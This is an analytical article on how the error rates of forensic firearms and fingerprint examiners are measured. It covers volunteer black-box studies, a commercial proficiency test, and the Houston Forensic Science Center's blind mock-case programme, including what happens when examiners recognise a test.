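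This criticism is weaker for the study as it was finally run. Monson and colleagues say that volunteers did not need to be AFTE members, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation said their laboratory was not accredited. The larger point still stands, because only 173 of the 256 people who showed interest took part, and nobody knows how the others would have done. Monson and colleagues say some dropped out before opening a packet, once they saw how much work it would be. If so, they were not avoiding hard items, but people with time for extra comparisons may still differ from people without it.

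If examiners skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the error rate among the rest comes out too low. Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in a 2021 palm print study by Eldridge and colleagues, which had released more data than most. Of the 328 people who enrolled, 185 reached a decision on at least one different-source pair. Those 185 left 37% of their assigned different-source pairs without a decision.

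Examiners who worked outside the United States were only 18% of active participants in that study but made half the false identifications. They were also somewhat more likely to leave over half their items blank, as were examiners from unaccredited laboratories, who were also less accurate. Two other groups with higher error rates, people not currently working as examiners and people without formal training, did not leave noticeably more blanks. Taken together, these results are modest evidence that the missing answers would have been worse than the ones the researchers received.

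Khan and Carriquiry then simulated how much this could matter. From the FBI/Ames bullet results, they estimated that at least 17.9% of the different-source comparisons were missing. They simulated a population in which ten examiners were wrong more than half the time, and assumed that examiners skipped 87% of the items they would have got wrong. The simulated study showed a false positive rate of 0.7%, similar to the real study's, although the true rate in the simulated population was 3.6%.

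The 3.6% is an illustration, as Khan and Carriquiry say, not an estimate of the real error rate. The FBI later released data that do not fit the simulation. Each examiner had answered either all the items or exactly half, and all the false identifications came from examiners who had answered everything. This pattern suggests that some examiners returned only one of two packets, rather than picking out the easy items. The data do not establish whether the examiners who stopped halfway were weaker.

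Khan and Carriquiry propose remedies that do not require hidden tests. Researchers could invite a random sample from professional membership lists and publish every assigned item, answered or not. They could also find out who testifies by sampling court records, which Khan and Carriquiry found possible but difficult when they tried it in one state.

### How the items compare with casework

Monson and colleagues argue that their error rates may be an upper limit for casework, because they chose guns and ammunition that mark poorly. This is plausible for a fresh cartridge case from a good pistol. But their bullets were test-fired and collected under controlled conditions, while crime-scene bullets are often bent, broken or corroded. The NIST and Noblis results suggest that damage mostly leads to more inconclusive answers, but the study had too few badly damaged bullets to measure the effect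 precisely, so the results don't show that casework errors are rarer.

Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) take a much harsher view in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*. These statisticians reviewed 28 studies against the standards for medical tests. They argue that the same standards should apply to firearms examiners because, like radiologists reading mammograms, examiners make subjective judgements from images.

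With a few exceptions, they found the same flaws everywhere:

- Nobody calculated beforehand how many examiners, guns and items the study needed.
- Neither the examiners nor the guns and ammunition were a representative sample of those in real cases.
- Researchers treated inconclusive answers as correct or ignored them.
- The confidence intervals were missing, or failed to allow for the same examiners and the same guns appearing many times.
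- Researchers did not adjust for missing answers.

The fourth flaw partly applies even to the FBI/Ames study, which handled it better than most. Its statistical model allowed each examiner a separate error rate, but Monson and colleagues acknowledge that it did not account for differences between guns. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow. Cuellar and colleagues add that pooling the studies would not help, because they share the same weaknesses.

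They conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners "remain unknown", and that statements about the common origin of bullets based on individual characteristics have no scientific basis. The first conclusion follows from their review if it means a rate for the whole profession or for a particular examiner. The second goes further than the studies' flaws justify. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners identified 77% of same-gun bullet sets and 0.7% of different-gun sets, so they made identifications about 100 times as often when the bullets came from the same gun. Even at Khan and Carriquiry's hypothetical 3.6%, the ratio would be about 20. Volunteer bias could shrink this gap considerably, but it seems unlikely to remove it. A court still cannot learn from these figures how often the examiner testifying before it is wrong.

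Cuellar and colleagues say that researchers could improve their studies by first surveying the guns and ammunition that turn up in crimes, then drawing a sample from them. The same information would help a laboratory that makes its own mock cases, which has the advantage that it can take the mix of guns and damage from its own files.

### The commercial test of 2023

Commercial proficiency tests partly avoid the volunteer problem, because accreditation requires testing even examiners who would never sign up for a study. But the tests are usually easy. Error rates on firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major vendor, are generally 1% or less. Scurich and Albright report that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make proficiency tests easier. Examiners cite their test results in court as proof of skill, although CTS says its tests do not establish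 error rates for the profession.

In a later test, 23-5262, each examiner received sample bullets from one known gun and had to say whether that gun had fired any of four other bullets. It had fired none of them. Bullets 2, 3 and 5 came from a second gun with matching class characteristics. Bullet 4 came from a different type of gun with polygonal rifling, which should have made it easy to eliminate.

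| Bullet | Identification (wrong) | Elimination (right) | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 88 | 135 |
| 3 | 51 | 92 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 275 | 3 |
| 5 | 53 | 92 | 135 |

On the three harder bullets, examiners gave 161 wrong identifications in 840 answers (19.2%), and 37% of definite answers were wrong. These errors are not independent. About 22% of examiners (roughly 62 people) made at least one, so those who went wrong usually did so on two or three of the bullets, which makes sense because the three came from the same gun. The test was in effect one difficult question given to 280 people, and a different pair of guns could have produced a very different figure.

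AFTE, the examiners' association, set up a committee, which ruled out swapped samples and concluded that the errors were real. Some examiners told the committee they had assumed there must be a match somewhere. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's rules, including one who believed inconclusive answers were no longer allowed and chose the nearest definite answer. Some had treated a lack of disagreement between the marks as agreement. The committee recommended changes to the test and better training in laboratory policy.

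Scurich and Albright think this puts too much blame on individuals and too little on the test and the discipline. The committee found that the bullets varied from kit to kit. One member had bought two kits and judged that the bullets in only one of them supported a definite conclusion. Examiners who gave different answers may therefore have been looking at different evidence. CTS also accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct, partly because three laboratories that tried the kits beforehand had produced both answers. Scurich and Albright want tests to include items of varying difficulty, use scoring rules that the testers can justify in advance, and ask examiners to rate their confidence in each answer.

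Neither the 19% figure nor the usual 1% is a casework error rate, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the items and on what examiners expect. In the FBI/Ames study, 10 of 173 examiners wrongly matched at least one pair of bullets, although each judged between 7 and 28 different-source sets. In the commercial test, more than a fifth of examiners did so when only one other gun of the same class was involved.

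Examiners probably expect matches in real cases as well as in tests. Police sometimes ask a laboratory to "match these bullets to this gun", and a lead from the national firearms database comes with an instruction that an examiner must confirm it. An examiner who guesses that a test must contain a match may also assume one in a real case, where the request has already suggested the answer. An ordinary proficiency test cannot separate this habit from the influence of a police request, because it doesn't include one.

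### Knowing that it is a test

Most of these weaknesses can be fixed without secrecy, using remedies such as harder items, random invitations and complete data, but examiners' awareness of being tested cannot. Monson and colleagues give practical reasons for testing openly. US rules on research with human subjects required the examiners' informed consent, and secretly adding thousands of items to the work of laboratories in 41 states would have risked mixing test bullets with real evidence.

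The Bullet Black Box Working Group acknowledges that participants' awareness of being tested could have raised or lowered their error rates. Some may have taken more care than usual because they knew it was a test, and others less because their answers were anonymous and mistakes had no consequences for them. In a commercial test, a mistake can have consequences for the examiner, and colleagues may check the answers before the laboratory returns them. None of these studies gave the same items to examiners who did not know they were being tested, so none can show how large the effect is or whether it raises or lowers error rates.

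Small programmes have tested firearms examiners without telling them. Kerkhoff and colleagues, quoted by Cuellar and colleagues, reported in 2018 that their partly hidden testing programme had yielded only 53 conclusions, and that a good estimate of the rate of misleading evidence would take a much larger sample. Cuellar and colleagues left this study and Houston's blind tests of firearms examiners out of their 28 studies because they considered them exploratory.

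## Building a mock case and putting it into routine work

Evidence reaches the Houston Forensic Science Center through the city's police department, so a mock case must arrive the same way. Besides a bullet or a fingerprint, it needs a plausible crime, a police case number, a place in the police property room and an officer who wants the result. By the end of 2018 the laboratory's quality division had put 932 mock cases into routine work, and examiners had recognised 51 of them as tests. Hundl and colleagues describe the procedure for the whole laboratory, and Neuman and colleagues add detail on firearms.

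### Inventing the case

Before testing began in a section of the laboratory, staff studied the types of item, packaging, offences and request wording in that section's usual cases. Most of the toxicology section's cases, for example, are blood samples from suspected drunk drivers, so the mock blood cases are drunk-driving cases too.

For each mock case, a member of the quality division fills in a worksheet with a subject's name and date of birth, an address, and the type, date and time of the offence. The name comes from a website that generates fake identities, and the address from an online map of Houston. The case number comes from the police department's records system. Staff generate it close to the date of the supposed offence, because analysts can tell from a case number roughly when police opened the case.

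Someone then has to make the evidence. Blood evidence is the simplest to make, because a vendor sells tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration. Staff write down the concentration, take off the vendor's label and pack the tubes in the collection kit that police use. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundl and colleagues, 2019) describes the first 317 of these cases. The blood contained no alcohol in 89 of them and had one of five concentrations between 0.08 and 0.25 grams per 100 millilitres in the other 228.

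For drug cases, staff buy pure drugs and dilute them, or use real drugs that the police are about to destroy. For DNA cases, they put saliva from volunteers, or body fluids from a vendor, on swabs or objects such as knives. For digital cases, they buy a phone and use it for a while so it contains calls, messages and searches.

The quality division records the expected result before it submits the case, and the accuracy of this record depends on how staff learned the result. Staff know what is on a phone if they typed the messages themselves, but if they bought it second-hand, a manager extracts the contents first. Supervisors likewise analyse the drugs from the police before anyone submits them. The expected result for the second-hand phones and the drugs is therefore itself a laboratory result, and if the person who produced it and the analyst use the same faulty method, they may both make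 the same mistake.

### From the property room to the report

On the day of submission, staff enter the case in the police department's evidence system and take the item to the property room, where it gets a police barcode. Drugs go to the separate narcotics counter. Blood kits and fingerprint cards go to the laboratory the same day without a request, under a standing agreement with the police. Everything else stays on a shelf until an officer requests an analysis.

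Analysts can see who made a request, so the requester has to be a real officer. At first the quality division emailed an officer and asked them to submit the request. In 2017 the laboratory installed new case-management software that hides which cases are tests from everyone outside the quality division. Staff also got a portal where they can submit a request in the name of an officer who has agreed to this.

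They then tell the officer that a test case carries the officer's name. An analyst with a question may contact the officer, who could otherwise give the test away by not recognising the case. Because of the warning, the officer also knows not to act on the report, a benefit that Hundl and colleagues do not mention.

Most sections assign mock cases at random, as they do real ones. In the latent print section, managers assign most of the mock comparisons themselves, because an examiner who kept finding the same invented person in the database might become suspicious. Drug supervisors give similar mock cases to analysts who do not sit near each other, because neighbours had noticed the resemblance. Under both arrangements, some managers know which cases are tests and could treat them differently. Sometimes the quality division does not tell the latent print managers which cases are tests either,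 and lets the software assign them at random.

After the analysis, the quality division records the reported and expected results, the analyst, the methods or instruments used, and the dates of submission and report. It can then look for slow steps and faulty instruments as well as wrong answers. Some mock cases also test how sections work together. For example, if a mock item comes with requests for both fingerprints and DNA, the quality division can check whether the DNA analysts got it first, as the laboratory's rules require.

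### Fingerprints from volunteers

The latent print section does two jobs, and each needs its own kind of mock case. One is *processing*, which means making prints on an object visible. To test it, staff wipe a smooth object, such as a drinks can, tool or phone, with alcohol to remove old prints. A volunteer then rubs their fingers in skin oil and handles the object as its owner would, and staff record the volunteer's identity.

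The other job is comparison, mostly of prints that officers have already taped onto *lift cards*. To make a mock card, a volunteer touches a clean, smooth surface, varying the pressure and sometimes twisting or sliding the finger, as people do when they grip things. Staff dust the print with black powder, lift it with tape and stick it on a blank police card. They make these cards in bulk. Each card also needs a case number, a date, an offence, an address or a description of a car, the name of the officer who supposedly lifted the print, and a sketch of where it was.

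The administrator of the local fingerprint database allowed the laboratory to enter five sets of the volunteers' prints under aliases. An examiner who searches the database for a good mock print should therefore find what looks like a stranger with a record.

The laboratory registers all its staff in the state and federal databases under their real names when it hires them, so a search of either could return a colleague as a match. The quality division avoids this by relying on the section's rule that examiners search prints from property crimes and non-violent crimes only in the local database. Every mock fingerprint case is therefore a burglary, a car theft or something similar.

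This works, but it means the programme never tests an examiner on a murder. Examiners may take more care over murders or feel more pressure to find a match, and they search larger databases in those cases. The programme cannot measure how these differences affect their accuracy.

Aliases also run out. If each mock case uses one alias and no examiner should see the same alias twice, five aliases and the 17 examiners who reported on prints in 2018 would allow 85 cases, less than nine months' supply at ten cases a month. After that, the laboratory needs new volunteers and has to ask the database administrator to enter their prints.

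### Bullets and cartridge cases

Managers of the firearms section make the mock evidence themselves. They fire guns that the police are about to destroy, guns that belong to staff, or guns from the laboratory's reference collection, which it keeps for parts and training. The collection is the easiest source, but examiners know many of its guns, and it lacks some models that are common in real cases. The police guns are unfamiliar to examiners, but the choice is limited and some are in poor condition.

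A mock firearms case may include the gun or only what it fired. Half of the 51 cases that Neuman and colleagues analysed had nine or more items, and one had 41. Like real cases, these mock cases included fragments and unfired rounds as well as bullets and cartridge cases.

Keeping track of which gun fired each item is difficult because the examiner decides how to number the items. If a manager submits six bullets, three from each of two guns, the manager cannot know in advance which will become item 4. Managers therefore mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen, whose ink the examiner does not see during the examination. After the report, they can find the mark and work out which gun fired item 4. If an item has a distinctive feature, a written note about it may be enough.

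Managers often use two guns of the same class, such as two pistols of the same model, so that examiners cannot settle the comparison on class characteristics alone. Neuman and colleagues say that 290 of the 570 determinations (51%) came from two guns of the same class, and that the correct answer for such comparisons is elimination. But only 143 comparisons in the whole data set had elimination as the true answer, so the 290 probably include same-gun comparisons from cases that managers built with two guns. In the example with six bullets, 6 of the 15 possible pairs are of bullets from the same gun.

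Mock cartridge cases skip the usual entry in NIBIN, the national ballistics network, but staff package them as though the police had entered them.

### Keeping mock evidence out of real investigations

Evidence from a mock case could do harm if it entered a national database, because police elsewhere would treat it as evidence of a real crime. Each discipline has its own safeguard against this, but each safeguard leaves a step of the real process untested.

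| Evidence | What could go wrong | Safeguard | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prints | A state or federal search names a laboratory employee, or the mock print stays on file as evidence of an unsolved crime | Mock cases involve only crimes for which examiners search the local database | State and federal searches |
| DNA | A volunteer's profile enters the national DNA database as that of an unknown offender | Analysts first compare every unknown profile with an internal file of staff and purchased samples | The search of the national database |
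| Cartridge cases | The network links an invented crime to a real one | Mock cartridge cases never enter NIBIN | The network's search and the leads it produces |

The last row is especially important if the police supplied the gun, because someone may have used it in a crime. A mock cartridge case from it could then produce a lead in a real investigation.

When Houston extended the programme to DNA and latent prints in late 2016, it tested only the early stages because of "the complexity of interfacing with federal databases" (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). DNA staff received mock items only in the search for biological material, and latent print staff only in processing. Mock fingerprint comparisons began in November 2017.

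The DNA safeguard is a check that the laboratory needs anyway. The laboratory keeps staff profiles on file so that analysts can recognise their own DNA if it contaminates a sample, and a volunteer's mock sample matches a profile in the same file. However, a mock DNA case has to end once the profile has been interpreted, so the test would miss mistakes in deciding whether a profile qualifies for the national database or in entering it.

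Mock evidence is kept in the same property room and laboratory as real evidence. It has its own case number, barcode and custody record, so the controls that keep real cases separate should also keep a mock case separate from them. If these controls fail, the mix-up could affect a real defendant, but the laboratory would have learned that its real cases were also at risk of being mixed up with each other.

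The invented paperwork carries a smaller risk. A computer-generated name may belong to someone who lives in Houston, and the street address is real. If the entry stayed in the police records system without a label, an officer might later find it while looking up that person. A laboratory that copies the method would benefit from agreeing with the police on how to label or delete mock records once each case is finished. Any label added earlier would have to be hidden from analysts until then.

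### One case in twenty

Houston introduced the tests gradually, starting with blood alcohol in September 2015, then firearms and drugs that December, and finally audio and video in June 2018. By then it had set each section a target equal to 5% of the cases the section completed in an average month of the previous year. According to Hundl and colleagues, 5% does not overload a section and, over time, yields enough results to estimate error rates.

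The table shows the monthly targets for 2018. The right-hand column estimates the monthly caseload as 20 times the target. This estimate is rough for the smallest sections because the laboratory rounds to whole cases.

| Section | Mock cases a month | Implied caseload a month |
|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 30 | 600 |
| Toxicology | 14 | 280 |
| DNA and body fluids | 10 | 200 |
| Latent print comparison | 10 | 200 |
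| Latent print processing | 3 | 60 |
| Firearms | 1 | 20 |
| Phones and computers | 1 | 20 |
| Audio and video | 1 | 20 |

Some sections missed their targets in 2018. The target for drug cases was 30 a month, or 360 for the year, but the laboratory submitted only 291 mock drug cases in the three years to the end of 2018. DNA also fell short, with 36 cases since October 2016 against a target of ten a month. Fingerprint comparison did much better, with 120 cases in the first 14 months.

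A flat percentage spreads the work fairly, but it gives most of the tests to the sections with the most cases, even if other sections are more likely to make mistakes. The drug section's target is 30 times the firearms section's, although drug analysts identify substances with instruments and firearms examiners rely on judgement. The firearms section took five and a half years to complete its 51 mock cases, shared among 11 examiners. One was the primary examiner in 11 cases, and two others in only one each. Most cases contain several comparisons, but those within a case share the same guns and the same examiner.

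A laboratory could instead set a minimum number of mock cases for each examiner, or test the disciplines that depend most on judgement more heavily. In a small section, that would add a lot of work. Giving each of Houston's 11 firearms examiners one mock case a month would add 11 cases to about 20 real ones, and examiners would probably start to suspect every case.

### When the testers make the mistake

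Hundl and colleagues report that every unexpected result through the end of 2018 came from how the sample was prepared, not from the analysis. In one case, the quality division submitted what it thought was cocaine, and the analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine. The analyst was right, because staff had contaminated the sample with methamphetamine while preparing it.

In another, staff dipped a cigarette in PCP, a hallucinogenic drug, but the analyst did not detect any, and a supervisor who re-analysed the cigarette confirmed the result. The PCP was a purchased laboratory reference sample, probably too dilute to leave enough on the cigarette to detect.

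In both cases, a tester who only compared the report with the expected answer would have blamed an analyst who had done nothing wrong. A preparation fault can also hide an analyst's error. If the analyst had missed the methamphetamine, the report would have said "cocaine", as the quality division expected, and nobody would have looked for a problem. Such faults can go undiscovered because testers tend to check their own work only when a result surprises them. Analysing part of every sample before submission and keeping some for later would help, and would also make it harder for a laboratory to dismiss a real error as a preparation fault.

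The problem is subtler with blood alcohol. The tubes that should have contained 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres gave results between 0.073 and 0.078, all slightly below the vendor's figure. Moral and colleagues point out that the differences are within the measurement uncertainty of about 9%, and they found that evaporation was negligible. But the mock cases alone cannot show whether the vendor's blood contained slightly less alcohol than stated or the laboratory measured slightly low. The shortfall matters at 0.08 because that is the legal limit for drivers in Texas. With the same 6% shortfall, a driver whose sample contained 0.25 would still be over the limit.

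In firearms, managers lost track of the true answer for 12 of the 570 determinations, because either they had forgotten to mark the bullets or the ultraviolet ink had rubbed off during the examination. The examiners had called all 12 inconclusive. The section manager compared the bullets again and could not reach a conclusion either, which Neuman and colleagues take as support for the examiners. The manager's result does suggest that the comparisons were hard, but it doesn't establish the true answers, so the researchers were right to exclude the 12 from their analysis.

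Early on, managers also did not always record which gun they had used, so it is sometimes impossible to tell whether a bullet came from a gun that marks bullets well, and they did not consistently record which comparisons they expected to be inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues want managers to record these expectations in future. Otherwise a manager has to judge whether an inconclusive answer was reasonable after seeing that the examiner gave it.

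Some mock items give unpredictable results even when nobody makes a mistake. Touching a crowbar may leave no usable print, and touching a knife may leave too little DNA. If an analyst finds no prints on a mock item, the quality division checks whether they used the right techniques in the right order, because it cannot know whether there were any prints to find.

### Easy cases and hard cases

How hard testers make each case has a large effect on the results. In *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?*, Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020) found that in announced fingerprint tests, the items examiners considered most like real casework were also the hardest and had the lowest-quality prints.

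Houston deliberately includes hard cases in its firearms tests. Four of the mock cases used Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, and others contained damaged bullets and fragments. Neuman and colleagues argue that a blind test full of easy comparisons would add little to the announced tests, and that hard ones show the method's limits. They accept that examiners may therefore answer "inconclusive" more often in the mock cases than in real ones.

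Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, measured the quality of mock fingerprints with LQMetrics, software that rates prints from 0 to 100. The study covered 376 prints in 144 mock cases, according to CSAFE. The average score was 53.4. The researchers called prints above 65 "good", those from 45 to 65 "bad" and those below 45 "ugly" (CSAFE, *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, 2025). The mock prints were spread evenly over the three groups, and examiners' accuracy varied with quality.

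An even spread is useful for comparing the groups, but real casework may have a different mix. Suppose examiners err on 0% of good prints, 2% of bad ones and 10% of ugly ones. These error rates and the two casework mixes in the table are invented.

| Print quality | Error rate | Mock cases | Casework with clear prints | Casework with poor prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 33.3% | 60% | 20% |
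| Bad | 2% | 33.3% | 30% | 30% |
| Ugly | 10% | 33.3% | 10% | 50% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **4%** | **1.6%** | **5.6%** |

The examiners are equally skilled in all three columns, but the overall rate more than triples between the clear casework and the poor casework. A laboratory can correct for this if it rates its real prints with the same software and weights the mock results to match. The correction depends on how accurate the ratings are, and a mock print lifted from a clean, smooth surface may get the same score as one from a dirty car door and still be easier to interpret.

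The same caution applies to bullets. A pair from two guns of the same class may be hard to judge but still cleaner than crime-scene evidence. Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory, told Undark that his quality division has been trying to make bullets that look as though they went through a person and hit a wall. Until it succeeds, the mock cases will contain too few of the damaged bullets that examiners receive from shootings.

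Testers also decide how many comparisons involve items from different sources. In Houston's firearms cases, 386 comparisons involved items from the same gun and 143 involved items from different guns. Only the second group can produce a false identification, so only about a quarter of the total of 570 tests for that error. Managers could learn more about false identifications without submitting more cases by building more of them around different guns. If they went too far, though, examiners might notice that matches had become rare and start to expect eliminations.

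## Keeping the test hidden, and what changes when examiners recognise it

A mock case measures ordinary work only if the examiner believes it is real. Houston's analysts recognised some of their tests, and the quality division used their reasons for suspicion to make the tests harder to recognise. Researchers later used the recognised firearms cases to study whether examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. Examiners seem to answer "inconclusive" more often, but the evidence comes from very few people and other specialists dispute it.

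### How often the disguise failed

Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples between September 2015 and December 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 of those as tests, or 5.7%. But 40 of the 901 were firearms blind verifications, which the examiners already knew about. Without those 40, analysts recognised 51 of 861 mock cases, or 5.9%.

The correction is small. The differences between sections are much larger.

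| Section | Completed mock cases | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Latent print processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Latent print comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones and computers | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| **All mock cases** | **861** | **51** | **5.9%** |

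The drug section had a third of the mock cases and 31 of the 51 recognitions. The firearms section had the highest recognition rate, but with only 25 cases its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The three sections with no recognitions completed 30 cases between them, so their true combined rate could still be nearly 10%.

One plausible reason for the spread is how much of the evidence the testers have to fake. A fingerprint examiner with a lift card sees tape, powder and a few handwritten lines. A drug analyst or firearms examiner handles an object with a colour, texture and smell, and the object has sometimes been in the laboratory before.

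These are minimum rates, because Hundl and colleagues could count only the recognitions that analysts reported. The early tests were the easiest to spot, though, so by 2018 the rate may have been lower than the three-year average. Hundl and colleagues do not break the count down by year.

### What gave the tests away

Most of the clues were small departures from what analysts see every day.

| Clue | Section | What Houston did about it |
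|---|---|---|
| Handwriting too neat for a police officer | Toxicology | Staff wrote more messily or with the other hand |
| Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers, analysed in one batch | Toxicology | No specific fix reported |
| Packaging unlike the police property room's | Firearms and others | Staff studied how the property room packs evidence |
| Purchased drugs that did not look like street drugs | Seized drugs | Police supplied drugs they were about to destroy |
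| Nearly identical spectra from two neighbouring analysts | Seized drugs | Supervisors gave similar cases to analysts who sit apart |
| A gun from the laboratory's own reference collection | Firearms | Managers turned to police guns due for destruction |
| Fired evidence that looked "too clean" | Firearms | Staff have been trying to make realistically damaged bullets |
| Prints that were too good, or in odd places on a crowbar | Latent print processing | No specific fix reported |
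| The quality division's name in the chain of custody | Latent print comparison | No specific fix reported |

The spectra came from an infrared instrument, which records how a substance absorbs light as a pattern that an analyst can compare with a neighbour's. Two analysts had received portions of the same sample at the same time.

Staff could avoid another run of consecutive case numbers by generating the numbers on different days and sending the kits in one by one, though this would take more trips to the property room. A volunteer could force something open with the crowbar, instead of just picking it up, before anyone looks for prints.

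The chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held an item, is hard to disguise because the laboratory cannot falsify it without undermining a safeguard that courts depend on. In the recognised fingerprint case, the examiner saw the quality division's name in the record because the division had fetched the item from the property room for a full confirmation of a database match. Only six mock fingerprint cases had gone to full confirmation by then, so the low recognition rate for comparisons comes almost entirely from cases that stopped before this stage. An evidence technician who also carries real items could fetch the test items instead of the quality division.

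Finding guns that examiners won't recognise as test items is still a problem. Neuman and colleagues still listed the reference collection as a source in 2022, although Undark reports that the laboratory does not often use it for blind tests. Examiners can also recognise a test when the gun is new to them. One examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Peter Stout told Undark that it smelled too old. Guns that have sat in police storage could have the same smell.

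The 2017 case-management software helped too. Houston also has case managers, who stand between the people who request tests and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the Houston Law Review, calls such a system necessary for blind testing. It also removes a source of bias in real cases, because analysts who don't talk to the detective don't hear what the detective expects.

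To make mock cases believable, the quality division had to imitate the mistakes officers make when they pack and label evidence. Hundl and colleagues conclude that these mistakes happen far too often in real cases, a problem they noticed only because they were trying to copy it.

### A gift card for a right guess, a dollar for a wrong one

The laboratory wanted analysts to report suspected tests, so it gives a Starbucks gift card to anyone who correctly identifies a mock case. Anyone who mistakes a real case for a test pays one dollar. Either way, the analyst has to explain the suspicion, and the quality division uses the reasons behind correct guesses to improve later tests.

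The amounts encourage analysts to report a suspected test well before they are certain. Suppose the card is worth $5, an invented figure, and a wrong guess loses $1. An analyst who thinks there is a chance *p* that the case is a test gains 5*p* − (1 − *p*) dollars on average by saying so, which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. Guessing without a clue loses money on average because only about 1 case in 20 is a test. A clue roughly four times as common in mock cases as in real ones, which might be just a slightly odd form, raises the odds from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 5, enough to make reporting worthwhile.

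The 5.9% is hard to interpret without the number of wrong guesses, which would show how often analysts suspect real cases. If analysts flagged 6% of mock cases and 1% of real ones, then in a run of 2,000 cases with 100 tests they would flag 6 tests and 19 real cases, and most suspicions would be wrong. If they flagged no real cases, every suspicion would be correct. Some analysts did guess wrong, since Stout told Undark that a few paid their dollar in pennies, but Hundl and colleagues do not report how many wrong guesses there were.

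They say the drawback is that the reward created a "hyperawareness" of the programme. Analysts who might win a card have a reason to search the packaging for clues, which may draw some of their attention away from the evidence. Those who guess correctly presumably also share their clues with the rest of the section.

If hyperawareness leads analysts to treat every case as a possible test, they treat real and mock cases alike, so the mock results still describe the laboratory's casework, though not that of a laboratory without such a programme. The extra caution may also be a benefit. Hundl and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Cowan and Koppl suggesting that blind tests can cut error rates by as much as 46%, depending on how biased the examiners are and what penalties they face. Nobody has shown a reduction of that size in a working laboratory.

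The measurement suffers when an analyst singles out one case as a test and handles it differently from the rest.

### Why knowing might change the answer

People often behave differently when they know they are being studied, which psychologists call the *Hawthorne effect*. Laboratory examiners who recognise a test might therefore take more care and make fewer mistakes. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which LaMotte and colleagues sent laboratories some announced samples and others disguised as routine submissions. The laboratories made more false positive and more false negative errors on the disguised samples. The study is nearly fifty years old and appeared in a public health journal, so it is at best indirect evidence about bullets.

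Examiners who compare patterns can also protect themselves by calling a comparison inconclusive. *A call for open science in forensics*, a critique of the FBI/Ames firearms study, describes the decision using two cut-offs for perceived similarity. Examiners report an identification above the upper cut-off, an elimination below the lower one, and an inconclusive result in between. Two equally perceptive examiners can have very different error rates if one sets the cut-offs further apart.

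An examiner who knows that a case is a test has a reason to move the thresholds for identification and elimination further apart, so that more comparisons end as "inconclusive". A wrong identification on a test can damage a career, while most firearms testers, including Houston's managers, do not treat a defensible "inconclusive" as an error. In a real case, the examiner has some reason to move the thresholds closer together, because detectives want an answer.

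Until recently, the evidence that firearm examiners answer differently when they know they are being tested was indirect. Examiners in a 2022 survey, *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, estimated that about 20% of their casework was inconclusive. The share has exceeded 50% in black-box studies, whose volunteers know they are taking part. This comparison is weak because the survey relied on the memory of people who chose to take part, Undark gives the survey's figure as a share of cases while the studies count individual comparisons, and the studies used guns and ammunition selected because they mark poorly.

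### Recognised and unrecognised tests in Houston

The Houston data allowed a closer comparison because examiners had recognised some mock firearms cases but not others. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, analysed the data with Thomas Albright of the Salk Institute and Stout, Donna Eudaley, Maddisen Neuman and Callan Hundl of the Houston programme. They published the result as *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*.

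The study was observational. Managers had built the mock cases for quality control, and the researchers afterwards compared the answers in cases examiners had recognised as tests with the answers in the rest. According to Undark, three of the 11 examiners had recognised tests, including both bullets and cartridge cases. The share of inconclusive answers was 43.5% higher when the examiner had recognised the test.

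The 43.5% increase is relative. Examiners called about 40% of the mock comparisons inconclusive overall. If the share was 40% in unrecognised tests, it would be about 57% in recognised ones, or 17 percentage points higher.

By the same arithmetic, recognition cannot account for the whole difference between tests and casework. In the results that Neuman and colleagues published in 2022, examiners reached no conclusion in 42.5% of comparisons that had a definite true answer. If they had recognised every one of those tests, dividing by 1.435 would give an inconclusive rate of about 30% for unrecognised tests. They recognised only some, so the true rate must be higher still, and well above the 20% that examiners reported for casework. The managers' deliberately difficult items probably explain much of the remaining difference, and the survey respondents may also have underestimated how often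 they reach no conclusion.

Scurich told Undark that the analysis was "direct proof" of an effect that practitioners had dismissed as speculation. The analysis is more direct than the comparison with the survey, since the recognised and unrecognised tests shared a laboratory, a group of examiners and a method of making evidence, but it is less certain that recognition caused the difference.

### Other explanations for the gap

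The number of recognised cases is probably very small. Examiners had recognised 3 of 25 mock firearms cases by the end of 2018. At that rate, the 51 cases completed by mid-2021 would include about six. Each case yields about 11 related comparisons, so one unusual case can change the total substantially.

Suppose examiners made 70 comparisons in the recognised cases and called 40 of them (57%) inconclusive. Suppose one of these cases had six bullets from a gun that marks poorly, and the examiner called all 15 possible pairs inconclusive. Without that case, the share falls to 25 of 55 (45%), and most of the gap disappears.

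Nor did examiners recognise tests at random. Whatever exposed a test may also have affected how hard it was, and the effect could go either way:

- An examiner who gets a badly marked set of bullets from two guns of the same model may find it suspiciously awkward. The difficulty would then cause both the suspicion and the inconclusive answer.
- Evidence that looks "too clean" should be easier to compare than casework. Recognised tests of this kind would produce fewer inconclusive answers, and the comparison would understate the effect of knowing.
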